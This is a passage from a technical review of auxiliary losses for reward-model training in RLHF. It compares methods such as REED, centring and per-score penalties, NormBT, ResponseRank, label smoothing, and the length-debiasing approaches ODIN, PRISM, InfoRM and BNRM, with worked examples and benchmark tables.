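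Metcalf and colleagues tested two prediction losses. The "distillation" loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual encodings of the next state, with the actual encoding held fixed during the update. The "contrastive" loss trains the network to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. REED trains on its prediction and preference losses in turn, whereas GRM adds its losses together. Each time new comparisons are due, the network first trains on next-state prediction with all steps collected so far, then on the comparisons.

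Fifty comparisons of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, while the additional data comes from the 500,000 or more steps the agent takes during training. The table compares agents trained using PEBBLE, an established method for learning from comparisons, with and without the distillation version of REED. Each figure is a fraction of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

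| Comparisons | Walker: without | with | Cheetah: without | with | Quadruped: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.1 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED needs only a tenth as many labels. This holds for the four-legged robot, where 50 comparisons with REED did better than 500 without it. For the other two robots, 50 comparisons with REED performed as well as somewhere between 100 and 500 without it. The contrastive version gave broadly similar results.

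The choice of second task mattered most when labels were scarcest. For robots that learned from camera images, Metcalf and colleagues also tried training the network to match each image to an altered copy of itself. On walking with 50 comparisons, this left performance at 0.06, the same as with no second task, while the distillation version of REED raised it to 0.18. With 1,000 comparisons, image matching raised performance from 0.11 to 0.46, and REED to 0.68.

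REED's results were weaker on tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. On a button-pressing task with 2,500 comparisons, performance was 0.37 without REED and 0.49 with the contrastive version, but 0.58 when states and actions were encoded separately with no prediction task. The same change in architecture also beat contrastive REED on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, so next-state prediction was not the source of the gain on either task.

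All the labels in these experiments came from programs with access to the true reward, some of which were designed to make errors. REED also helped when 10% of the labels were wrong. Because no labels came from people, the experiments did not test the assumption that human judgements follow outcomes.

### How much weight to give the second task

The effective weight of a text loss depends on how the loss is written. In GRM's SFT version, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 together scale each token's gradient by about 0.001. A comparison's gradient has a weight of up to 1, but the token gradients add up over a response, which can have hundreds of tokens. Yang and colleagues found that α mattered most of the settings, and that both 0 and 0.1 gave worse out-of-distribution accuracy than values in between. With a linear reward head, a smaller α of 0.001 worked better.

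In their experiment with the usual SFT loss and 40,000 comparisons, raising the loss weight α from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, which removed most of the gain over ordinary training. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training set fell only from 70.8% to 69.7%, so such pairs are a weak guide to the right weight. A project with few labels should try values that differ by factors of ten and, if possible, test them on a small set of comparisons from another source.

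If the text loss is too strong, the hidden states stay suited to predicting words and change too little to give the reward head the features it needs. Freezing the backbone is an extreme case. With 40,000 comparisons, a frozen backbone was 4.9 points less accurate on familiar data than ordinary training. A strong text loss may also preserve preferences that the backbone acquired in pretraining, which ordinary training on human labels would have weakened.

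A policy loss such as the one in HAF-RM carries a different risk because it uses the same labels as the reward loss. Liu and colleagues found that even at half its usual weight, the policy loss made training much faster, but overfitting also began sooner. They kept the version of the network that did best on validation data.

Instead of setting a loss weight, REED's users choose how often to train the network to predict the next state. On the robot-arm tasks, successive states were so similar that the distillation version often learned to give every state the same encoding, which makes prediction perfect but leaves the features useless. The contrastive loss avoids this because the network must pick out the true next state, which it can't do if all encodings are identical. On the sweeping task, frequent training on prediction also made the reward model worse at predicting preferences, and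 Metcalf and colleagues got better results by doing this only at every fifth reward-model update.

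## Auxiliary losses that control the size and spacing of scores

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, g = r_c − r_r, so all the scores for a prompt can drift up or down together. The gaps can also grow without limit when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. If instead ten people judged the same pair and eight preferred the same response, the loss would be lowest at g = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

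Drift, a shift shared by all of a prompt's scores, doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it matters when developers compare scores across prompts, for example to keep only the training examples that score above a threshold. Growth in the size of scores matters in reinforcement learning, because doubling every score changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving the KL penalty. Some auxiliary losses limit drift or growth, and others set the gaps between scores using information about how strongly people prefer one response to another.

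### Centring penalties

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used in their ensembles is the squared sum of a pair's two scores. The loss to minimise is

−ln σ(r_c − r_r) + η(r_c + r_r)²,

where η is a small positive number. (Their paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, where it needs a minus sign.) Suppose one pair has scores of 5.2 and 4.4 and another has 0.4 and −0.4. Both gaps are 0.8, so the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.37 for each. The squared sum is 9.6² = 92.16 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the penalty moves the first pair's scores down towards zero.

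The penalty on the squared sum of the two scores pushes both in the same direction by the same amount, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss pushes them apart. The penalty therefore limits drift in their average but doesn't stop the scores from growing, since 50 and −50 also sum to zero. It also doesn't make scores comparable as measures of quality across prompts. If both answers to one prompt are excellent and both answers to another are poor, the penalty still pulls each pair's average towards zero.

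*BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for reward models that judge both images and text, leaves the penalty out by default after tests with weights from 0 to 0.1.

### Penalising each score

Fan and colleagues used a different penalty, r_c² + r_r², when they trained reward models on web text. It limits growth as well as drift, because

r_c² + r_r² = ½(r_c + r_r)² + ½(r_c − r_r)².

The first term on the right is half the centring penalty, and the second is half the squared gap. For scores of 5.2 and 4.4, the total is 46.08 + 0.32 = 46.4. For 0.4 and −0.4, it is 0 + 0.32 = 0.32. A perfectly centred pair is therefore still penalised, and the penalty falls only if the gap shrinks.

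Fan and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. If the scores are centred and the network orders every pair correctly, the loss for a pair with score gap g is −ln σ(g) + 0.005g², which is smallest when σ(−g) = 0.01g, at a gap of about 3.4. In their validation data, the average gap settled at around 4 with the penalty and grew much larger without it. A strong reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family also separated true from false continuations by about 4.

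The table shows their ablation with Llama 3.2 3B, in percentage points gained over the same backbone with an untrained head.

| Highest gain during training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| RewardBench 2, other areas | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Best-of-n selection, school mathematics | 2.8 | 5.4 |

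Scores on each group of RewardBench 2 areas peaked higher without the penalty, but the peaks came at different points in training, so the best average was lower. The differences on mathematics and safety are too small to mean much. Elsewhere in the paper, Fan and colleagues give the gains for the penalised setting as 16.1 and 5.4, and in the text they give the last figure in the table as 5.2.

The penalty has a larger effect on best-of-n selection. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and the reward model picked one. With the penalty, accuracy rose as the number of answers increased, then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small number of answers and eventually fell below that of a random pick, a severe form of over-optimisation.

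Since drift does not affect best-of-n selection, the benefit probably comes from limiting the gaps between scores, or from the penalty's effect on what the network learns. Fan and colleagues suspect that the penalty reduces the number of bad answers with extreme scores. They tested the penalty on one backbone and one task. Their training pairs were noisier than most human comparisons, so the gain may be smaller with human labels.

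### Sum-to-zero regularisation over a batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute over-optimisation to growing score gaps and trace this growth to the hidden states. With a linear reward head v, the gap is v · (h_c − h_r), where h_c and h_r are the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Because the length of v stayed near 1 throughout training, the network could widen the gap only by moving the hidden states further apart or by turning their difference towards v. During one epoch of ordinary training, the distance between the hidden states grew and varied more across pairs. The hidden states also had a different range of lengths on unfamiliar prompts and responses than on the training data.

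Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds λm² to the loss, where m is the mean of all the scores in a training batch. This is a looser constraint than centring each pair. For example, a batch with the pairs (5.2, 4.4) and (−4.4, −5.2) has a mean of zero and so no penalty, although each pair has a squared sum of 92.16, which per-pair centring would penalise.

Hong and colleagues explain that the penalty pulls back extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each score. But the gradient of λm² is the same for every score in the batch, so the penalty does not pull extreme scores back more than others. The gradient they give is for a penalty on the individual squared scores, like the one Fan and colleagues used. This mismatch makes it uncertain why the method works.

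To test the method, Hong and colleagues had a gold reward model, ArmoRM, label 51,200 pairs, and trained four backbones with four seeds each. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each reward model reproduced ArmoRM's ranking of four responses to a prompt. τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The arrows show the change from ordinary training to training with the penalty.

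| Backbone | New prompts | New prompts, responses from unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

The penalty helped the 3-billion-parameter models most, but unfamiliar response styles lowered every model's score by far more than the penalty raised it. Hong and colleagues also tried a loss that pushes each chosen score above zero and each rejected score below it. This loss limits how far the scores drift but encourages them to grow in size, and it did worse than ordinary training on every test. Dividing each gap by the overall size of the two scores did even worse, so the size of the scores seems to carry useful information.

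The penalty also helped in reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues trained policies against two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models, one ordinary and one penalised. In the second half of training, the scores ArmoRM gave the policies stalled with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

The results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more mixed. As λ increased from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, rose from 47.9% to 55.7%. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, where style favours the correct response, and from 74.3% to 72.5% on pairs with matching styles. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style without making it better at judging content. That may still be worthwhile, since accuracy on hard pairs was the best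 predictor of policy performance in the RM-Bench study.

A small policy trained against one of these reward models (λ = 0.001) won 9.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark that corrects for length. A policy trained against an existing reward model with the same backbone and data won 8.4%. The first policy's responses were 39% shorter. Another group trained the existing reward model, so other differences in training may explain part of the effect.

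*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the batch penalty on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, trained on 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. Adding the penalty left the model's RewardBench average unchanged at 72.2.

### Giving similar responses more weight

Xie and colleagues also start from the hidden states, but they focus on how much the network learns from each pair. The gradient for the reward head has size (1 − P)|h_c − h_r|, where P = σ(g). The first factor measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second measures how far apart the hidden states are. Two programs that differ by a single bug have much closer hidden states than a refusal and a harmful answer, so the network learns less from the programs even when it is equally wrong about both pairs.

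The NormBT method multiplies each pair's loss by μ/|h_c − h_r|, where μ is a running average of these distances. If μ is 20, a pair at a distance of 5 has a weight of 4, and a pair at a distance of 40 has a weight of 0.5. The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the hidden states change. Without the running average, the RewardBench average for Gemma 2B fell from 73.6 to 67.8, well below the score from ordinary training.

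Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with ordinary training on two backbones and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. NormBT raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 2.3 points and reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The larger gains on reasoning fit the argument, since reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states. On RewardBench 2, one NormBT model scored 34.2 and its ordinary counterpart 30.1. Neither score is far above the 25 expected from guessing on most of that benchmark.

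The method assumes that labels on similar responses are reliable. But people may disagree most about such pairs, and if a small dataset is carelessly labelled, the method would then give the most weight to the noisiest comparisons.

### Using the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is. Meta used this information for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 by subtracting a margin m from the gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

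L_margin = −ln σ(g − m).

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength instead:

L_scaled = −m ln σ(g).

Suppose the gap is 0.8 and m is 2. The gradient with respect to the gap has size 0.31 for the ordinary loss, σ(2 − 0.8) = 0.77 for the margin loss, and 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 for the scaled loss. Both modified losses make the network learn more from a strong preference, but they lead to different final gaps. If eight in ten people prefer the chosen response and m is 2 for every label, the margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.1. The scaled loss is lowest at 1.4, the same as for the ordinary loss, because multiplying a pair's loss by 2 has the same effect as including the pair twice.

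A mistaken strength label should therefore do less damage with the scaled loss than with the margin loss, because it changes the pair's weight but not its target score gap. With the scaled loss, σ(g) also remains an estimate of the fraction of people who would prefer the chosen response, which is not true with the margin loss.

Xie and colleagues tested both losses on the 80,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

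| Loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| Margin | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Scaled | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| NormBT | 73.6 | 77.0 |

(For ordinary training with Llama, Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.2, but their four category scores average 74.7.)

The scaled loss beat the margin loss with both backbones, but it barely improved on ordinary training, and the margin loss was worse than ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted to noisy strength labels. Unified-Feedback combines several datasets, so the same label may mean different things in different datasets. A dataset whose annotators all used the same scale might give better results.

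### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of preference strengths within a group of similar comparisons, so the strengths don't need a common scale. It can infer strength from signals that projects may already record, such as response times. People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others, so ResponseRank ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest.

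The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. Take two comparisons by the same annotator, with gaps g₁ for the faster one and g₂ for the slower one. The loss is

−ln[e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1)] − ln[e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰ and represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. This term trains the network to make both gaps positive, so that the chosen response scores higher. The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the slower comparison. When a group has only one comparison, the whole loss reduces to Bradley–Terry, so the same training run can include comparisons without a strength signal.

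Suppose two comparisons have gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The loss is 0.87 if the comparison with the larger gap was the faster one and 1.76 if it was the slower one. The ordinary loss is 0.64 in both cases because it ignores the order. ResponseRank therefore controls how gaps compare with one another but does not limit their size, since the loss keeps falling if both gaps grow and the difference between them grows too.

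Kaufmann and colleagues simulated both the preferences and the response times, with a different response speed for each group of comparisons. In these simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary training on the full dataset with 61% to 83% of the data. It also recovered the true sizes of the gaps more accurately.

They then used MultiPref, a set of human comparisons of chatbot responses in which four annotators judged every pair. They trained reward models with 30 seeds for each of three strength signals.

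| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Response time | no benefit |

Response time may have failed to indicate preference strength because the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which took time however strong the preference was. A simpler labelling task might give a cleaner signal, but the savings from using response time have so far appeared only in simulation.

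With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. This reduces the labelling for a project that already collects several labels per pair. If ordinary training needed 1,000 pairs with four labels each, ResponseRank would need about 700, or 2,800 judgements instead of 4,000. But those 2,800 judgements could instead label 2,800 different pairs once each, and the result does not show which use is better.

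The ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting, so part of its benefit on familiar data may have little to do with preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, even a version with random rankings beat a reward model trained for three epochs with the ordinary loss. The random version did not help on RewardBench 2, where the ranking had to contain real information to improve results.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks, using differences in true reward as the strength signal. The reward models were generally more accurate and the agents did somewhat better, but many of the differences were within the margin of error over five runs.

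### Label smoothing and noisy labels

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

L_smooth = −(1 − ε) ln σ(g) − ε ln σ(−g).

Without smoothing, the gradient widens the gap in proportion to 1 − P. Smoothing reduces this to 1 − ε − P, which is zero when P = 1 − ε and negative beyond that point, so the loss narrows any gap that has become too large. With ε = 0.1, the ideal gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Some software instead spreads ε evenly over both possible answers, as in the formula in *RRPO* (2025), which describes a method for training emotional speech systems. An ε of 0.1 then gives each label only a 5% chance of being wrong, and the ideal gap is about 2.9.

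Label smoothing makes more sense when annotators sometimes mislabel even obvious pairs, for example by clicking the wrong button or not paying attention, than when they only disagree about close pairs. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that disagreement, since it predicts an even split when the score gap is near zero. If mistakes are about equally likely on every pair, 1 − ε is a better target than 1 because it is the probability that the recorded choice is correct. Smoothing matters most when each pair has only one label, because the network can otherwise memorise the mistakes.

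Label smoothing cannot correct errors that follow a pattern. If annotators regularly prefer a longer but inaccurate answer, the smoothed target still favours that answer on every such pair. A single value of ε weakens reliable labels along with doubtful ones.

Christiano and colleagues instead handled mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. On obvious pairs this implies the same error rate as smoothing with ε = 0.05, but surprising labels have much less effect on training. Suppose the network scores the chosen response 4 points below the rejected one. The gradient has size 0.98 in ordinary training, 0.93 with smoothing and only 0.24 with the random-answer model, which in effect treats the label as a probable mistake. This protects a good reward model from bad labels, but it also makes a bad reward model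 slower to correct its confident errors. Unlike smoothing, the random-answer model does not stop score gaps from growing.

The evidence for label smoothing in reward models is weak. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it lowered the RewardBench average by 2.3 points with Gemma and 0.3 with Llama. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning fell from 75.4% to 72.3%, while Llama's rose slightly. They argue that smoothing weakens the already small signal from pairs with similar hidden states. Consistent with this, adding NormBT to smoothing raised Gemma's average from 70.0 to 73.5. Smoothing also did badly when Yang and colleagues optimised policies against reward models trained with it. A project should therefore have evidence of random labelling errors before using it.

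## Auxiliary losses against shortcuts such as length

Annotators sometimes favour longer answers more than their quality justifies, and a reward model can learn the same bias even when the size of its scores is limited. Some auxiliary losses penalise scores that correlate with length or another known shortcut. Others restrict the features that the reward head can use, to try to remove shortcuts without having to specify them.

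### How labels teach a shortcut

Suppose that a dataset has 100 pairs, and that in each pair one response is better and one is longer.

| | People chose the better response | People chose the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| The better response is longer (70 pairs) | 60 | 10 |
| The better response is shorter (30 pairs) | 20 | 10 |

People chose the longer response in 60 + 10 = 70 pairs, so a reward model that scores length alone is right 70% of the time, and one that scores quality alone is right 80%. The two models make identical predictions on the 70 pairs in the first row, so only the other 30 pairs can be used to distinguish them.

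Suppose a response's score is the sum of a if it is the better of the pair and b if it is the longer. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when a + b = ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79 and a − b = ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69, which gives a ≈ 1.24 and b ≈ 0.55. So even a network that recognises quality perfectly gives a bonus for length. The standard error of b is about 0.26, so another sample of 100 pairs could give a bonus near 0 or near 1. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.08 but b stays at 0.55, because the preference for length is in the labels.

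Real networks start further from the right answer, because length is easier to detect in a response than quality. A network that can't yet detect quality does best by giving the longer response a bonus of ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers, which is much easier than improving them.

### A separate head for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put two linear heads on the same hidden states, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, and two further terms divide the work between the heads:

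L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

L_orth = |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the heads' weights. L_length reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's output is perfectly correlated with length and the quality head's output is uncorrelated with it. L_orth pushes the two heads' weights towards orthogonal directions in the hidden states. Because a quality head with zero weights would satisfy both terms, Chen and colleagues also fix the norm of each head's weights. After training they discard the length head, so the policy trains on r_Q alone. The method assumes that the part of preference correlated with length is unwanted.

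They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Kendall's τ between score and length fell from 0.42 with ordinary training to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

GPT-4 judged the policies, but it tends to favour long answers, so Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best ones at each average length. The policies trained with ODIN did better at every length above about 210 tokens, with both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the ordinary reward model had a larger tuning budget, which included capping its scores and subtracting a penalty for each token. Eight students also compared policies of matched average length on 60 prompts, and preferred the ODIN policies' answers at all three lengths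 tested.

ODIN addresses only the length shortcut. A reward model trained this way can still favour flattery, for example, because nothing in the loss measures it.

### Invariance to a list of features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, treats a shortcut as a group of transformations, such as making a response longer or more formal, that should leave its score unchanged. In theory, averaging a measure of similarity over all the transformations gives a new measure that ignores the shortcut. That average is intractable, so the practical loss uses measured features φ_j instead:

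L = −ln σ(g − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ_j ρ(r, φ_j)²

K = Σ_j α_j exp(−[φ_j(y_c) − φ_j(y_r)]² / ω_j²)

As before, g is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The weights α_j sum to 1, and ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls as a feature differs. When the two responses match on every feature, K is 1 and the extra margin in the loss is λ₁; both fall close to 0 when the responses differ greatly. The network therefore learns slightly more from pairs where the listed shortcuts can't explain the choice. The last term penalises any correlation between scores and features across a batch.

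Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1. A margin of 0.1 changes the gradient with respect to the gap by at most 0.025, so the correlation penalty may matter more than the margin. Ye and colleagues measured length and vocabulary variety with simple rules, and had GPT-4o rate other features, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), from 0 to 10.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone, PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, 3.1 points above ordinary training and 0.8 above the Generalizable Reward Model. PRISM trained on about 796,000 comparisons, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform with few labels. Rating every response in a dataset that size means judging up to 1.6 million responses on each feature. Any errors in the ratings also affect the penalty, and the penalty doesn't cover shortcuts missing from the list.

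### Limiting what the features can carry

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, don't specify any shortcut. They add a variational information bottleneck, which makes the network pay for every piece of information that it passes to the reward head. For each response, the network outputs a mean μ_k and a variance v_k for each entry of a short vector s. It then draws s_k = μ_k + √v_k · ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and a small network f turns s into a score. The loss is

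L = −ln σ(f(s_c) − f(s_r)) + β(KL_c + KL_r),

where KL = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + v_k − 1 − ln v_k)

for each response and β sets the price of information. An entry with mean 0 and variance 1 for every response costs nothing, but it contains only noise. An entry with mean 2 and variance 0.01 is a reliable signal and costs about 3.8. Training should therefore keep a feature only if it lowers the preference loss by more than β times its cost.

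The bottleneck can easily retain length, which alone lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 in the made-up dataset and takes only a single entry to encode. Incidental details of single responses don't predict other labels, so they are less likely to lower the loss enough to offset the penalty for encoding them. The bottleneck should therefore reduce memorisation, but it can't separate length from quality when both predict the labels.

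The clearest benefit in the experiments was reduced over-optimisation. In one simulation, a gold reward model labelled pairs for about 20,000 prompts, and Miao and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels. The gold score rose and then fell for policies trained against an ordinary reward model, but kept rising for those trained against InfoRM. The researchers also trained reward models on human comparisons. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer in 54.5% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. When the ordinary policy was trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

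A longer version of the work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), tests four backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters. InfoRM gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on RewardBench but only 0.4 to 1.2 on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained against the ordinary reward model. This may be because the ordinary policies grew wordy as they over-optimised, so the difference in length doesn't prove that the bottleneck removed length from the features.

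The 2025 version also uses the vectors s during policy training. Miao and colleagues found that answers with typical signs of over-optimisation, such as repetition or excessive caution, lie far from the SFT model's answers in this space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance in each direction by how much the SFT answers vary in that direction. They subtract a penalty computed from this distance from the reward. They also use the distance for a warning signal, which is the share of answers at distances that fewer than 1% of SFT answers should reach.

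The distance penalty was most useful on prompts about harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still over-optimised. With a Qwen 2.5 7B backbone, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM alone on these prompts, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%. With the distance penalty, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

### Sparse non-negative factors

Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (BNRM), the method that Duan and colleagues compared with the Generalizable Reward Model, restricts the features differently. The score is the sum of θ_kΦ_k over 1,024 factors, where θ_k is specific to the response and the weight Φ_k is the same for every response. Neither can be negative, and both are random draws from distributions that the network learns. The loss is

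L = −ln σ(g) + η(KL_θ + KL_Φ),

where the KL terms pull these distributions towards a fixed one that favours small values, so factors that don't help across the whole dataset should get weights near zero. The method assumes that a shortcut occupies factors of its own and that those factors are less consistently useful than the ones for quality.

The table shows accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. Duan and colleagues also tested InfoRM, which a separate group developed.

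| Method | Gemma 2B: same collection | HHH | MT-Bench | Gemma 2 2B: same collection | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 76.8 |

BNRM beat ordinary training by 5.4, 13.3 and 6.1 points on the three tests with the older backbone, but by only 2.7, 3.6 and 3.5 with the newer one. InfoRM lost its advantage on two of the three tests with the newer backbone. Both methods helped less when the backbone was stronger, as did the Generalizable Reward Model on HHH-Alignment.

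BNRM also has the most direct evidence on small datasets. Duan and colleagues trained the older Gemma on 1,000 to 20,000 comparisons, and BNRM's advantage over ordinary training grew as the data shrank. On RewardBench, BNRM with 1,000 comparisons did about as well as ordinary training with 20,000. Ordinary training did poorly with this backbone, reaching 64.5 with 40,000 comparisons, so the reduction in data needed may be smaller with a better one. When a quarter of the 40,000 labels were wrong, BNRM reached 78.3% on HHH-Alignment and ordinary training reached 61.5%.

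The sparsity penalty may not be the main cause of these gains. The default η is 0.00001, so a KL term of 1 for each of the 1,024 factors would add only about 0.01 to the loss. With η ten times smaller, BNRM still scored 72.7 on RewardBench. The random draws and the restriction to non-negative factors could account for much of the improvement.

Two experts also compared answers from a policy trained against a BNRM reward model with those of the language model it started from. They preferred the trained policy's answers in 51% of cases and the original model's in 31%. This shows that the reward model was useful, but not that it was better than an ordinary one.

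### What a low correlation with length can hide

Chen et al., Ye et al. and Duan et al. all report that their losses nearly removed, or greatly reduced, the correlation between score and length. Accuracy is less encouraging on pairs where judging by length or style would give the wrong answer. The table separates held-out pairs for ODIN by whether people chose the longer response, and uses the easy and hard pairs of RM-Bench for the other methods.

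| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy when length or style favours the correct response | Accuracy when it favours the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, OpenAssistant | 0.42 | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, OpenAssistant | 0.01 | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary, Gemma 2B | 0.49 | 76.4% | 33.6% |
| BNRM, Gemma 2B | 0.12 | 82.9% | 36.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | near 0 | 90.6% | 46.9% |

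(The ODIN rows give Kendall's τ and the others Pearson's correlation, which for Gemma covers hard pairs only.)

All three methods still did worse than guessing when length or style favoured the wrong response. BNRM improved more on easy pairs than on hard ones, so the gap between easy and hard pairs grew from 43 to 47 points. Formatting may explain part of this gap on RM-Bench, but the ODIN figures concern length alone. People chose the longer response in 66% of the held-out pairs. The accuracies in the table imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's quality head therefore favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did, although its scores had almost no correlation with length.

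Both can be true because the correlation is measured across responses to different prompts. ODIN computes its penalty separately for the chosen and the rejected responses in a batch. Suppose the longer response is always chosen, and every chosen response scores about 1 and every rejected one about 0. Within each group the scores don't vary with length, so the penalty on the quality head is almost zero, even though the longer response scores higher in every pair.

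PRISM computes its penalty over all the responses in a batch, so the network can still favour the longer answer to each prompt. It can cancel the overall correlation between length and reward by giving lower scores to all answers on prompts that call for long ones. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

A stricter penalty would use the correlation between the difference in the two responses' scores and the difference in their lengths. A project can also check for reliance on length without changing the loss, by measuring accuracy separately on held-out pairs where the chosen response is longer and on those where it is shorter.

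### Does the loss also remove real preferences?

A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. In the made-up dataset, the longer response is better in 70 of the 100 pairs, so a perfect judge of quality would favour it 70% of the time. Forcing that share down to 50% would make the judge wrong on at least 20 pairs, and a stricter penalty on length would cause more of these errors.

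ODIN's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and rose by 6.1 where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell slightly because there are about twice as many pairs of the first kind. In some of the pairs it newly got wrong, the extra detail may have made the longer response better, while in others padding may have swayed the annotators. Held-out labels can't separate these cases because they come from the same annotators as the training labels.

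Miao and colleagues reply that people may value detail but not length itself, and that their shorter answers still did well in GPT-4's comparisons. The student evaluation of ODIN is stronger evidence, because the policies had similar average lengths and people still preferred those trained on the quality head, so that head must have kept much of what makes an answer good. But a comparison at equal length can't show how long answers should be. If ODIN makes them too short, a developer could add a length bonus to r_Q, which would at least make the preference for length deliberate.

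The objection is more serious for PRISM, because the features that Ye and colleagues extract include creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is close to what the reward model is supposed to measure, and a strong penalty on its correlation with the score would discourage the model from rewarding it. The penalty in their experiments was weak enough that the preference labels could usually outweigh it. At the highest weight they used, 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the loss.

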